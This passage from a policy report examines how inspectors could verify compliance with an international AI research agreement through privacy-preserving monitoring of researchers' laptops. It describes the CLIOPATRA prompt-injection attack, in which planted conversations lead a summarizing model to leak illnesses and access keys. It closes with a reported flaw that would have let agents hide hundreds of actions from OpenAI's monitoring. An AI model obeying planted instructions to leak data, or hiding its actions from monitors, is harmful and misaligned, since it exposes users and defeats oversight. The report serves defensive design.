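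Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, had more success against their own copy of Clio, which they filled with public chats and invented medical conversations. In their attack, an outsider plants conversations that Clio groups with the target's. The planted conversations contain instructions that lead the summarizing model to reveal private details. With Qwen models, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the illness from up to 65% of the target conversations, almost without error. With Claude models, the figure was 17%, and it fell to 2% when the system held 100,000 conversations, even though the attacker then knew five symptoms. Clio's automated privacy check caught none of the 163 leaks that Annamalai and colleagues gave it.

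Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical, since an outsider would not know when to plant the conversations or which questions researchers would ask. Annamalai and colleagues reply that someone involved in a study might know both. The attack seems more plausible against device monitoring, because any employee could write instructions into a monitored file and the monitoring would run all the time. The attack can also extract business secrets. With Claude models, it recovered 56% of the access keys (passwords that programs use) in a set of invented coding conversations.

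### Limits on what leaves the system

One defense is to limit the classifier to a few fixed verdicts, such as "permitted" and "not permitted". Annamalai and colleagues expect preset labels to give an attacker fewer opportunities than free-form summaries, although a rare label can still point to one person. In Scher's code-review example, the finding is that some code contains a new training algorithm. This reveals more than a one-word verdict would, but it gives the inspector a reason to investigate.

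Redaction removes names and other sensitive details from text before anyone reads it. Language models do this unevenly. Annamalai and colleagues had a small Claude model summarize medical conversations using Clio's prompts, which tell the model to leave out identifying information. The summaries still revealed the person's gender in 53% of the conversations and the illness in 49%. Research would be harder to redact than a medical conversation, because the secret is often the idea itself, and removing it would leave an inspector with nothing to judge.

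Pseudonyms would let software follow one researcher's work without showing her name. The client could replace the name with a code calculated from a secret key, so that the same person had the same code each week. Inspectors could then identify her in stages. They would see the code first, learn her role and project if a second review upheld the flag, and learn her name only if two key holders agreed. One key holder might work for the verification authority, and the researcher's colleagues would elect the other. Each would hold half the key, and both halves would be needed to use it. Pseudonyms weaken over time, because working hours and project details accumulate under the same code. In a team of three, a two-week absence could be enough to identify someone.

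Deleting unflagged records after 30 days, for example, would limit what a thief or a curious official could find. But if the authority learned of a new prohibited method a year later, it could not search older work for it. A compromise would be to delete the central copies, keep the commitments for several years and require the company to preserve the original files. Inspectors could then ask for a particular old file and check that nobody had altered it.

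The system should also log each query, with the inspector's name, the question, the reason and the time. If the host and the authority both kept copies, neither could edit the log unnoticed. The log would discourage inspectors from browsing out of curiosity, although it could not undo a disclosure. It would also help both sides notice a series of individually harmless questions that together revealed too much.

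### Why yes-or-no answers still leak

A yes-or-no answer can cut the number of possibilities in half. Suppose a company's secret is a training setting that could be any whole number from 1 to 1,024. An inspector asks whether it is above 512, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 256 or 768, and so on. Ten answers reveal the exact value, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Each question might look like a reasonable check on the scale of an experiment.

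Counts can leak information in a similar way. If an inspector asks how many people in a team of twelve have a flag, then asks again with one member left out, the difference between the answers shows whether that person has one. Removing small groups does not always help. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the software hides the high-frustration category, anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

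Anthropic limits this risk by drawing a new random sample for each study and says it would reconsider its analysis if it ran several studies on one sample. Inspectors would have to ask about the same researchers week after week, so they could not rely on new samples.

If the authority hides its classifier from the company, the company cannot tell what it checks for. A result of "not permitted" might mean that a file contains a restricted method, or that it mentions a certain military customer. The company would reasonably want to read the classifier, but a dishonest company could then learn to evade it. Harack and colleagues suggest developing "meta-evaluations" to demonstrate that secret test code does what its owner claims, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

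A treaty could reduce the leakage by listing the permitted questions, capping the number asked each month and requiring both sides to approve new ones. Inspectors could first test each question on invented files, much as Anthropic's partners tested theirs on a public collection of chats. These rules would make investigations slower and less flexible, which might be a serious problem when inspectors found something unexpected.

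### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much the result of an analysis can reveal about one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. An analysis *M*, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results *E*. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of a result, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, adding or removing a record can change any probability by a factor of at most about 1.1. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7.

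Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise to the results. Suppose 12,000 of 20,000 monitored researchers use AI agents to submit experiments. With ε at 0.5, a common method would typically change the count by about three people, which would hardly matter. But if an inspector asks how many people at one company did restricted research this week, and the true answer is 1, the same noise could change it to 4 or −2.

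A better method of adding noise would not solve this problem, because inspectors need one person's behavior to change the result, and differential privacy is designed to prevent that. Let *E* be an alarm, and let each record contain everything the system holds about one researcher. If the system raises a false alarm 1% of the time without the violator's record, and ε is 1 and δ is zero, it can raise an alarm at most 2.7% of the time with it. To catch her 90% of the time, e^ε would have to be at least 90, which means an ε of about 4.5 or more. Her record could then make an alarm 90 times more likely.

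It would suit other parts of the system better. The authority could publish how often the software flags researchers in each country, or how many flags later prove false, without revealing whether any particular person was flagged. Governments and researchers could then judge the program without seeing the case files.

Urania applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot conversations. It adds noise when it groups conversations and when it counts each group's members, and it skips groups that appear too small. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a preset list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's summary using only the most common keywords. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that Google used Urania on real users' prompts.

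Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania. With ε at 25, between 15% and 51% of the illnesses it extracted were correct, depending on the model, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50, it was again 100% correct for one family of models. Both settings are far looser than normal practice, since e²⁵ is about 72 billion, so the test provides little evidence of how Urania performs at stricter ones. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both papers, so *CLIOPATRA* is not an independent assessment of Urania. It does acknowledge that Urania's summaries lose useful detail, including some topics, even at weak privacy settings.

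### Multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. For example, three companies could find out how many flagged projects they have in total. A company with four flagged projects splits that number into three random-looking pieces that add up to four, such as 31, −50 and 23. It keeps one piece and gives one to each of the other companies, which do the same with their own numbers. Each company then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to the total.

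More complicated versions can run a classifier. The verification authority would supply its secret classifier and the company its secret memo, and both would learn only the verdict. This would hide the classifier from a company that wanted to evade it, but the company would not know what question it was answering. The authority also could not tell whether the company had supplied the real memo, unless the system checked it against an earlier commitment.

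A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company could prove that the approved classifier returned "permitted" for the document matching a particular cryptographic commitment. Inspectors could check the proof without seeing the document or trusting the company's server. But the proof would not show that the classifier was right, or that the company had made commitments for all its documents.

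Both methods are slow for large models. PUMA, a multiparty system published in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token, or fragment of a word, with a model of 7 billion parameters and a prompt of only a few words. zkLLM, a proof system published in 2024, took nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model of 13 billion parameters. If a one-word verdict needed one pass, proving 200,000 verdicts a week would take about 50,000 hours of computation, enough to keep about 300 processors running constantly.

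A treaty organization could afford 300 processors. The greater problem is that a model of that size might judge research badly, and larger models would cost more. Newer systems may be faster, but in the near term these methods look more useful for simple claims. For instance, a company could prove that an experiment's code was on the approved list without revealing which item it was.

### Trusted hardware in practice

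Trusted execution environments are much faster, because the processor works on unencrypted data inside the protected area. Cloud companies sell the technology as "confidential computing". Phala, which sells such services, tested Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024 and found that the protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

Some consumer products already use this approach or a similar one. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple says its own staff cannot see the data, and it publishes the server software for outside researchers to examine. WhatsApp announced a similar service in 2025 for summarizing messages without letting Meta read them. These products are good evidence that protected AI analysis can work at scale. However, Apple and Meta want their systems to keep working, whereas a company hiding prohibited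 research would have a reason to break into its own servers.

Physical access to a computer makes it easier to defeat its processor's protections. In 2025, academic researchers did this to recent Intel and AMD server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment to the computers' memory. They could read protected data and, in one attack, forge the signed statements about which software was running. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist this kind of physical attack.

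Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that a government may doubt the security of a chip designed by a rival country. It predicts that attackers will be able to get around such hardware until developers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think countries could quickly start using the features already built into some AI chips, provided that both sides inspected all the hardware and monitored it continuously.

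These concerns favor putting trusted execution environments inside a jointly controlled facility, where guards from both sides could stop anyone from attaching equipment. Nobody could guard tens of thousands of laptops that way. The laptops could encrypt their records and make cryptographic commitments, and the facility could do the sensitive analysis. This would be a large project, and the parties might decide to give inspectors broader access instead.

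### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for nuclear warheads. A country that promises to dismantle a warhead has to prove that the object it presents is genuine without revealing its design to the inspector. One solution is an information barrier, an electronic or software layer between a measuring instrument and the inspector. The instrument measures something classified, such as the radiation from the object, and the barrier shows only whether the object passed.

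*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that the criteria for passing might be sensitive, because they have to describe real warheads. A research agreement would face the same problem, because a definition precise enough for software to recognize a prohibited training method might also teach people how to use it.

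Both sides also have to trust the barrier. The owner might worry that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector might worry that it passes everything. Another approach avoids measuring the secret at all. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a method from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory that compares two objects using radiation and film. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The owner prepares two films that already carry the inverse of a warhead's radiation image, and seals each in a box.
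2. The inspector chooses at random which film goes behind a warhead known to be genuine and which goes behind the object being tested.
3. Radiation passes through each object and adds its image to the film.
4. If the objects match, each image cancels its inverse and both films turn a uniform gray.

An owner with a fake warhead could prepare one film to match it, but would have to guess which film the inspector would put behind the fake. The chance of guessing correctly is one in two for one test and about one in 1,000 for all of ten tests. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of this approach experimentally. According to the paper, nobody has to protect the sensitive information afterward, because the instrument never measures it.

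Even so, *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) noted that arms treaties had long lacked a reliable, secure way to verify dismantlement. It simulated another zero-knowledge method and left open how small differences between objects of the same type would affect it.

Research would be harder to check than warheads. The film test compares an object with a genuine example, but inspectors of AI research would often be looking for methods that nobody outside the company had seen. Matching would also be harder, because two memos about the same training method might not share a sentence, while warheads of the same design are nearly identical. And a company would keep its prohibited research away from the inspectors rather than bring it to them, as the owner of a warhead does. The idea that transfers best is a device with one narrow job and a very simple output, which both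 sides examine before they use it.

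## How inspectors and employers could trust the software itself

All of these ways of analyzing records privately work only if the monitoring client collects accurate records. The host organization administers its staff's laptops, so it could remove the client, alter it or feed it harmless activity. Inspectors would need evidence that the approved client is running, unaltered, on every relevant machine. The host would also have reasons to distrust the client, which can read its researchers' files and would be installed on behalf of an international body that might employ citizens of a rival country. The client could also be used to steal the host's research or disable its computers.

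Scher does not say how inspectors or employers could trust the monitoring software. Computer security and nuclear inspections offer most of the necessary parts, but nobody seems to have combined them for this purpose.

### Device inventory and random checks

An inspector could register each laptop in person in the verification authority's own inventory, recording its serial number and a cryptographic key from its security chip. The host could not then easily substitute another machine. Inspectors would later arrive at short notice, choose registered laptops at random and examine them with their own equipment.

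Suppose 1% of the devices are noncompliant, because somebody has altered or removed the client. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a compliant device, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one noncompliant device is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This number barely depends on the total number of devices, which makes sampling cheap for a large workforce. It does depend on how many of the noncompliant devices are on the list. With 20,000 laptops in the inventory, 300 checks would give these results:

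| Noncompliant laptops | Number of them in the inventory | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 95% |
| 200 | 100 | 78% |
| 200 | None | 0% |
| 12 | 12 | 17% |

If the host left all 200 laptops out of the inventory, inspectors could examine every registered machine and still find nothing. A dishonest host would probably prefer this to tampering with a laptop that inspectors might select. Inspectors could sample people and rooms as well as devices. For example, they might choose a researcher at random and ask to see every computer she uses. This would help them find unregistered devices at a declared site, but not devices kept elsewhere.

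A twelve-person project would be hard to find even with an honest inventory. Inspectors would have to check about 4,400 laptops in one round for a 95% chance of finding it. Repeating the 300 checks every month would give them about an 89% chance over a year, if the team kept using the same altered laptops and could not restore them before inspectors arrived.

Whether that is good enough depends on how fast the research moves. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report on inspecting military AI systems, borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. The standard requires inspectors to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. Monthly sampling might meet it for a two-year project, but probably not for a two-month one. Mittelsteadt adds that even inadequate checks can discourage cheating, because a violator cannot be certain of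 escaping them.

### Reproducible builds

Developers write a program as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, which a computer runs. The host's engineers could read every line of the client's source code and still receive a binary that contained different code. Inspectors would have the same worry about any copy that the host had handled.

Both sides can compare two binaries by calculating a hash of each. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns data of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

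Compiling the same source code twice often produces binaries with different hashes, because the compiler may insert the current time or the name of a folder. Reproducible builds remove such differences. As SRLabs' *Reproducible Builds baseline assurance report* (2025) explains, the same source code in the same build environment then always produces the same output. The host and the verification authority could each compile the agreed source code on their own computers. If the hashes matched, both would sign the binary. Laptops would accept only a client with both signatures.

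A match shows that the binary came from the source code both sides had read, but the reviewers may have missed something harmful in that code. If both sides used the same compromised compiler, it could insert the same hidden code into both copies. A match also doesn't show which program a particular laptop is running.

### Measured boot and remote attestation

Most business laptops have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or a protected part of the processor that can record which software the machine loads. When the X-ray researcher turns on her laptop, each piece of startup software hashes the next piece before running it. It sends this hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM stores a running value that other software cannot set directly. A new measurement can change the value only by this rule:

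new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is the hash function, "old" is the current value, and || means joining two strings end to end. Suppose the startup code, the operating system and the monitoring client have measurements *a*, *b* and *c*. The value starts at 0 and ends at H(H(H(0 || *a*) || *b*) || *c*). If the host alters the client, *c* changes, and so does the final value. To hide the change, the altered client would have to find a further measurement that brought the value back to the approved one, which the hash function makes impractical.

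Remote attestation lets the authority check the value without visiting:

1. The authority sends the laptop a random number that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs that number and its stored value with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
3. The authority checks the signature against the key it registered for the laptop, then compares the value with a list of approved ones.

The random number prevents the host from replaying an old answer. Mittelsteadt proposes a similar comparison for weapons, in which inspectors keep the hash of the approved software as a long-term record of what the system should contain.

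The list of approved values would be hard to maintain. Every update to the startup code or the operating system changes the measurements, and tens of thousands of laptops from different manufacturers would install updates at different times. If the authority took two weeks to approve an urgent security update, the host would have to either leave its laptops insecure until then or install the update and be noncompliant.

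Attestation can also mislead inspectors. The host could leave the registered laptop running to answer every request correctly while the researcher worked on another machine. Someone who opened a laptop might be able to interfere with the connection between its processor and a separate TPM. Because the measurements describe software at the moment it loads, they can miss a later attack on the running client.

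The doubts a government may have about a rival country's AI chips apply to TPMs too. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, one problem that still needs research is how to scan a finished chip and confirm that its layout matches the published design.

### Status signals and tamper-evident logs

For evidence about the rest of the day, the client could send the authority a signed status message every ten minutes, containing the time and a number that goes up by one with each message. A missing number would suggest that someone had blocked or deleted a message. A TPM's signed statement also includes a count of restarts. If the count rose by two while the client reported only one session, someone might have started the laptop from a USB drive with a different operating system.

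Most gaps would be innocent. If 1% of 20,000 laptops stopped reporting on a typical day because of flat batteries, long flights or failed updates, inspectors would have 200 gaps to explain. A rule that treated unexplained gaps as violations would need generous allowances, or it would mostly punish people whose laptops had stopped reporting for ordinary reasons.

A tamper-evident log protects records that the client has already made. In a common design, the Merkle tree, the client hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. A million records need 20 rounds of pairing. The client sends the root to the authority with its status signals, and the records can stay with the host.

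Months later, an inspector might ask for one of those records. The host would supply it with 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The inspector would hash the record, join the result to the first supplied hash, hash the pair, and continue up the tree. If the final result matched the root that the authority already held, the record had been in the log and nobody had changed it. The 20 hashes occupy only 640 bytes. They reveal almost nothing about the other records, as long as the client adds random data to each record so that nobody can guess its contents.

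The tree, like a cryptographic commitment to a single document, covers only what the client recorded. If the client recorded a false description of an experiment, the tree would preserve it unchanged.

### What an intact client could still miss

A researcher could do prohibited work on a laptop that passes all of these checks, for example by using a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one. The client might detect only a single program with one large file, and not the code inside. The authority could ban virtual machines or require a client in each one, but engineers use them for ordinary testing, and some last only a few minutes.

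Mittelsteadt suggests checking weapons systems independently with a device that looks for unusual patterns in the radiation a computer emits as it runs code. This might suit a drone, which performs a limited set of tasks, but a researcher's laptop runs new code all day, so inspectors would struggle to define a normal pattern.

A more practical approach would be to test the whole system. Inspectors could run harmless mock experiments on randomly chosen laptops, using the same tools as researchers, and count how many appeared in the records. Security teams test their own defenses in a similar way. If only 70 of 100 mock experiments appeared, the authority would know the client was missing many experiments, even if every laptop had passed attestation. A perfect score would be less conclusive, since violators might use a method inspectors had not thought to try.

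### Malicious and faulty updates

A client installed at every leading AI company would be an attractive target for spies. The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network-management software, showed how an attacker could exploit such widely installed software. Hackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the system that compiled the company's Orion product. Their malware waited for a build to start, swapped in a source file with a back door, and then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it as a normal update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers then broke into about nine US government agencies and 100 companies.

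The customers' computers accepted the update because its signature was genuine. A reproducible build would probably have exposed the attack, since anyone who compiled the clean source code would have got a different hash from the update's. It would not have exposed a back door that the developers themselves had hidden in the source code.

An honest mistake can be just as disruptive. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, sent a new file of detection rules to its customers' Windows computers. The rules required the client to examine a 21st input value when the program had supplied only 20. The client tried to read memory it should not have, and because it ran in the kernel, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many kept crashing on restart, so staff had to repair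 them by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled around 7,000 flights.

Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to delay new versions of the program, but that setting did not apply to rule files. A similar mistake in a monitoring client would affect far fewer machines. However, it could stop work at every major AI company at once, and the companies in one country might suspect that the other country had caused it deliberately. It would also stop the monitoring, giving any violator an opportunity.

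### How the host organization could protect itself

The host could inspect the source code and take part in joint builds. It would also want to limit what the client could do after installation. None of these protections comes from a published design for device monitoring, and several would make the inspectors' task harder.

One option is to let data flow only outward. A data diode at the edge of the company's network can enforce this physically, using an optical fiber with a light source at the company's end and only a light sensor at the other. Nobody at the authority could then send commands through it. But remote attestation normally requires the authority to send a random number. The laptops could instead get the number from a public service that publishes random values, if both sides trusted it.

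A one-way connection would not prevent theft, because a thief needs data to flow outward. The host would want to see what the client was sending, but encryption that hides employees' records from their employer would also hide stolen files. As a compromise, the host could keep a copy of every encrypted message and choose a small random sample each month. The authority would hand over the keys to those messages, and the host could check that they contained only what the agreement allowed. Employees whose records were in the sample would lose some privacy.

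The client could also run with fewer privileges, and without any ability to change files or start other programs. Apple already lets monitoring programs work outside the kernel on Macs, and Microsoft has been developing something similar for Windows since the CrowdStrike outage. A crash outside the kernel would usually stop the monitoring but leave the computer running. But an administrator can more easily disable a client with fewer privileges or hide activity from it.

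Control over updates creates the same conflict. The host would want to test each update and refuse a bad one, while inspectors would fear that a refusal could leave a known weakness unfixed. The agreement could require signatures from both sides, a one-day trial on 1% of the laptops, and a deadline for the host to accept the update or explain its objection.

New detection rules should go through the same process, because an update to such rules caused the CrowdStrike outage. That would be difficult if the authority wanted to keep its rules secret from the host, which is a good reason to run the classifier on a separate system and have the client only record. Harack and colleagues recommend a similar division for AI verification in general, with transparent infrastructure and secret test content.

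### The UK's Huawei evaluation center

Since 2010, Britain has had a center for inspecting software from the Chinese company Huawei, a supplier it did not fully trust. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, under an agreement with the British government, to examine the equipment it sold to British phone and internet companies. In device monitoring, the host organization would be in Britain's position, because it would be accepting someone else's software, and the verification authority would be in Huawei's.

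Huawei owned the center, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Ernst & Young audited its independence every year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, chaired an oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei's headquarters had given the center only a subset of its source code, and that Huawei could not compile the same product twice and get the same binary. When the company delivered the code again, every new package contained more than the old one. After seven years of inspections, the center still could not show that British networks were running the software it had examined, and the board said it could offer "only limited assurance".

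Fixing the builds was slow. Considerable effort on four trial products had produced only one repeatable build by the 2018 report. By the end of 2019, the center had matched source code to binaries for eight product builds, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei was still treating this as a special project rather than a normal result of its build process, so the NCSC doubted the improvement would last.

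The center was better at finding flaws. It completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 and discovered critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-line equipment. Huawei's fix introduced another major problem. The NCSC did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but a careless flaw can be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate one, and inspectors may not be able to tell which kind they have found.

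In 2019 the center had to analyze five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four phone companies. If each AI company had its own version of the monitoring client, reviewers would also have to analyze each one, so an agreement should require a single version. The center normally reported flaws to Huawei, the NCSC and the affected phone companies at the same time, but at least once in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the details so that Britain could protect itself first. An AI company that found a flaw in the monitoring client might never report it, because the flaw could help the company evade inspection.

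The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* concluded that the center had remained independent and that Huawei had met expectations on matching its builds, but it found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering. It also criticized a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. A host that could influence which laptops are inspected would undermine random sampling in the same way.

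Britain eventually ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). It did so mainly because US sanctions had disrupted Huawei's supply of chips, so the NCSC could no longer manage the security risks. The UK government's *Final Huawei Designation Notice* also cited four years of the center's annual reports. The government has not published a new report since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. The center's work did accurately show how little Britain could be sure of. Its experience suggests that an AI agreement should require reproducible builds from the client's first version, before anyone depends on the software.

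### The IAEA's cameras and shared equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long dealt with the inspectors' side of the problem because it leaves equipment running in buildings that the inspected party controls. Around 2016 it had more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in place, according to its *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7*.

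The agency's newer cameras have housings that reveal attempts to open them, batteries that last for long periods, and three layers of cryptographic protection for their data. Its simpler metal seals each have unique markings on their inner surfaces, which the agency records before sending the seals out. Inspectors later bring the seals back to headquarters and compare the markings with the records. The agency also compares camera images with radiation readings, so a cheat would often have to falsify both.

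Equipment that the agency shares with a nuclear plant's operator is a closer parallel to a monitored work laptop. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) describes the agency's conditions for sharing it. The equipment stays under seal, and the operator can open it only when the agency is present. The agency approves and installs every software patch. Cryptography must protect the data before the operator can alter them.

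The agency assumes that a government trying to cheat would know everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, would probably have a copy to practice on, and might know of unpublished flaws in the operating system. Tolk, of Sandia National Laboratories, and Zendel, of the IAEA, warn that without authentication, an inspector asked whether anyone has ever tampered with the data can only answer, "I don't know". They add that building authentication into finished equipment is expensive and sometimes impossible.

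Shared equipment can reveal too much to the operator. Tolk and Zendel point out that an operator who sees the data also knows when the equipment has failed. If a motion sensor switches on a camera, the agency must disguise the signal so the operator cannot learn how sensitive the sensor is. A monitoring client that collected more data after a suspicious event would have the same weakness, because the host could watch for a jump in network traffic. The client could hide the jump by sending messages of the same size at regular intervals and filling unused space with random data.

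Work laptops could not meet most of the IAEA's conditions, because researchers take them home and employers constantly install software on them. By the agency's standards, they would be the operator's own untrusted equipment, whose data inspectors may use as additional information to check for consistency. Laptop records should probably have the same role under a research agreement, and inspectors should not conclude from them alone that a company is complying.

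Even well-protected equipment depends on the inspected country's continued cooperation. Israel Hayom's *In effort to avoid international condemnation, Iran claims progress on inspections* (2021) reported that the IAEA needed Iran's agreement in September 2021 to replace the memory cards in its own cameras. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. The agency knew at once that it had lost coverage, but the removed cameras could not record what happened afterward.

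## What inspectors could see and do after a flag

A flag would be a weak basis for accusing anyone, because in the earlier example about eleven of every twelve people the classifier flagged were innocent. Someone would have to find out what each flagged person had been doing, and inspectors would see more of the company's work and the researcher's private life with every further question.

Scher says little about this stage, beyond suggesting that automated methods should protect privacy by default and pass a case to people only when necessary. The sequence below is one way to do that. It draws on precedents including chemical weapons inspections, search warrants and the terms on which AI companies admit outside evaluators, but it is not a published proposal.

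### From a flag to a finding

| Step | Who approves it | Evidence needed | What the researcher and host can contest | How a false flag closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated recheck | Nobody, since it is automatic | Any flag | Nothing yet, because neither knows about the flag | The system logs the reason, and inspectors audit a sample |
| Redacted extract | One inspector | Project records do not explain the work | The host can hide unrelated secrets, with reasons | The inspector records the explanation and deletes the extract |
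| Questions to the researcher | A senior inspector | The extract suggests a restricted method or use | Both can object to questions unrelated to the flag | Both receive written notice |
| Access to the full record | An independent judge | The answers conflict with the records or leave a specific gap | The host can contest the scope, and the researcher can ask to exclude private material | The judge seals the record |
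| Site visit | The judge, at the authority's request | Records appear to be missing or false | The host can limit access to a room if it offers other evidence | Inspectors give the host a report clearing it |
| Finding | The authority's governing body | At least two sources, one of them outside the host's control | Both can reply in writing and appeal | The authority issues a formal clearance |

Suppose a training job for the company's chatbot uses the forty-line change that the researcher wrote for the X-ray model. A colleague switched the change on by editing a settings file, and the classifier flags the job. In the automated recheck, a second model would examine evidence the classifier did not have, such as the project's approval and the cluster's job log. If the job ran for four minutes on one chip, the colleague was probably checking that the shared code still worked, and the system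 could close the case. If it ran for three weeks on 500 chips, the case would go to an inspector.

The authority would need to protect the evidence before anyone questioned the company. It could order the company to preserve the project's records, but this would warn a guilty team. If the authority sent the same order for a dozen other randomly chosen projects, the team could not be sure it was under suspicion.

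The inspector would first see an extract, with names removed, showing the changed lines, the setting, the type of model and the size of the job. The company could black out unrelated secrets. But here the trade secret is also the evidence, so a technical reviewer both sides had accepted in advance could read the hidden passage and tell the inspector whether the method was new.

If the extract did not settle the matter, inspectors would question the researcher and her colleague. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff, and Scher suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct. An observer from her own government could protect her from a foreign inspector who wanted to recruit her. But if that government were behind the violation, its observer could intimidate her. A company lawyer could also intimidate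 her, so she should be able to bring an adviser of her own choice. The company could review the technical passages of the transcript for trade secrets without seeing the rest.

Scher suggests that an international judge approve search warrants. The authorities would appoint the judge with the host country's consent. The same judge could decide whether inspectors may read the full record. The inspectors' request would name the people, the project and the dates, and the researcher could ask the judge to exclude messages about her health or her union. Inspectors would read the files at the company, without taking copies, and check them against the monitoring client's cryptographic commitments. If the job was large and would finish before the authority could reach a finding, the judge could also order the company to pause it.

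A site visit would be most useful when the records might be incomplete. Inspectors could look for unregistered laptops, compare the chips in a server room with the inventory, and ask people at nearby desks what the team had been working on.

The inspectors who built the case should not decide it. Under the draft treaty, the decision might go to the Executive Council, where the United States and China could each protect their own companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states don't formally demand challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to investigate a suspected violation, when the violator has a powerful patron. They propose automatic triggers for AI inspections instead. For the same reason, no step before the finding should require one government to accuse another. The governing body should also be able to declare a case unresolved because evidence is missing.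 Otherwise, a company could clear itself by withholding enough evidence.

When a flag proves false, a clearance could cover the whole project for 90 days to prevent repeated flags. It would end early if the team used the method on another kind of model. The employer should not learn the researcher's name from a flag that closes before the interviews, because a manager might treat any flag as misconduct. The authority could also use closed cases to correct the classifier.

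### Whole-lab inspection

Scher's approach would begin with very little access and widen it when the evidence required, while the essay in AI Frontiers proposes broad access from the start. Under whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read, but not change, company communications, work logs, code and records of computing use. The essay compares this to what a chief information security officer can see, without the power to operate anything. Inspectors could also question employees, examine hardware, and use the company's AI agents, or outside ones they trusted, to search the data for possible violations.

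Inspectors would in effect have the full record and the right to visit from the first day. The essay suggests they start with the jobs using the most computing power and check whether these involve research into AI capabilities. They could also enforce limits on how long AI agents work without supervision. In the chatbot example, an inspector could open the team's chat, find the conversation about the settings file and perhaps finish the case in an hour. An inspector under the narrower system might need weeks, and would never hear about the job if the classifier missed it.

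Broad access would also protect better against a dishonest employer, because inspectors could compare what managers told them with what junior staff said and what the machines were doing. Governments could start soon because they would not need to wait for secure hardware or a jointly built data center, though they would need to train inspectors and agree on rules.

However, the essay relies heavily on companies' existing monitoring systems, which can have serious flaws. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards,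 but the evaluators had not verified this. An inspector with read-only access to the logs would have seen nothing wrong, because the logs would not have included the hidden actions.

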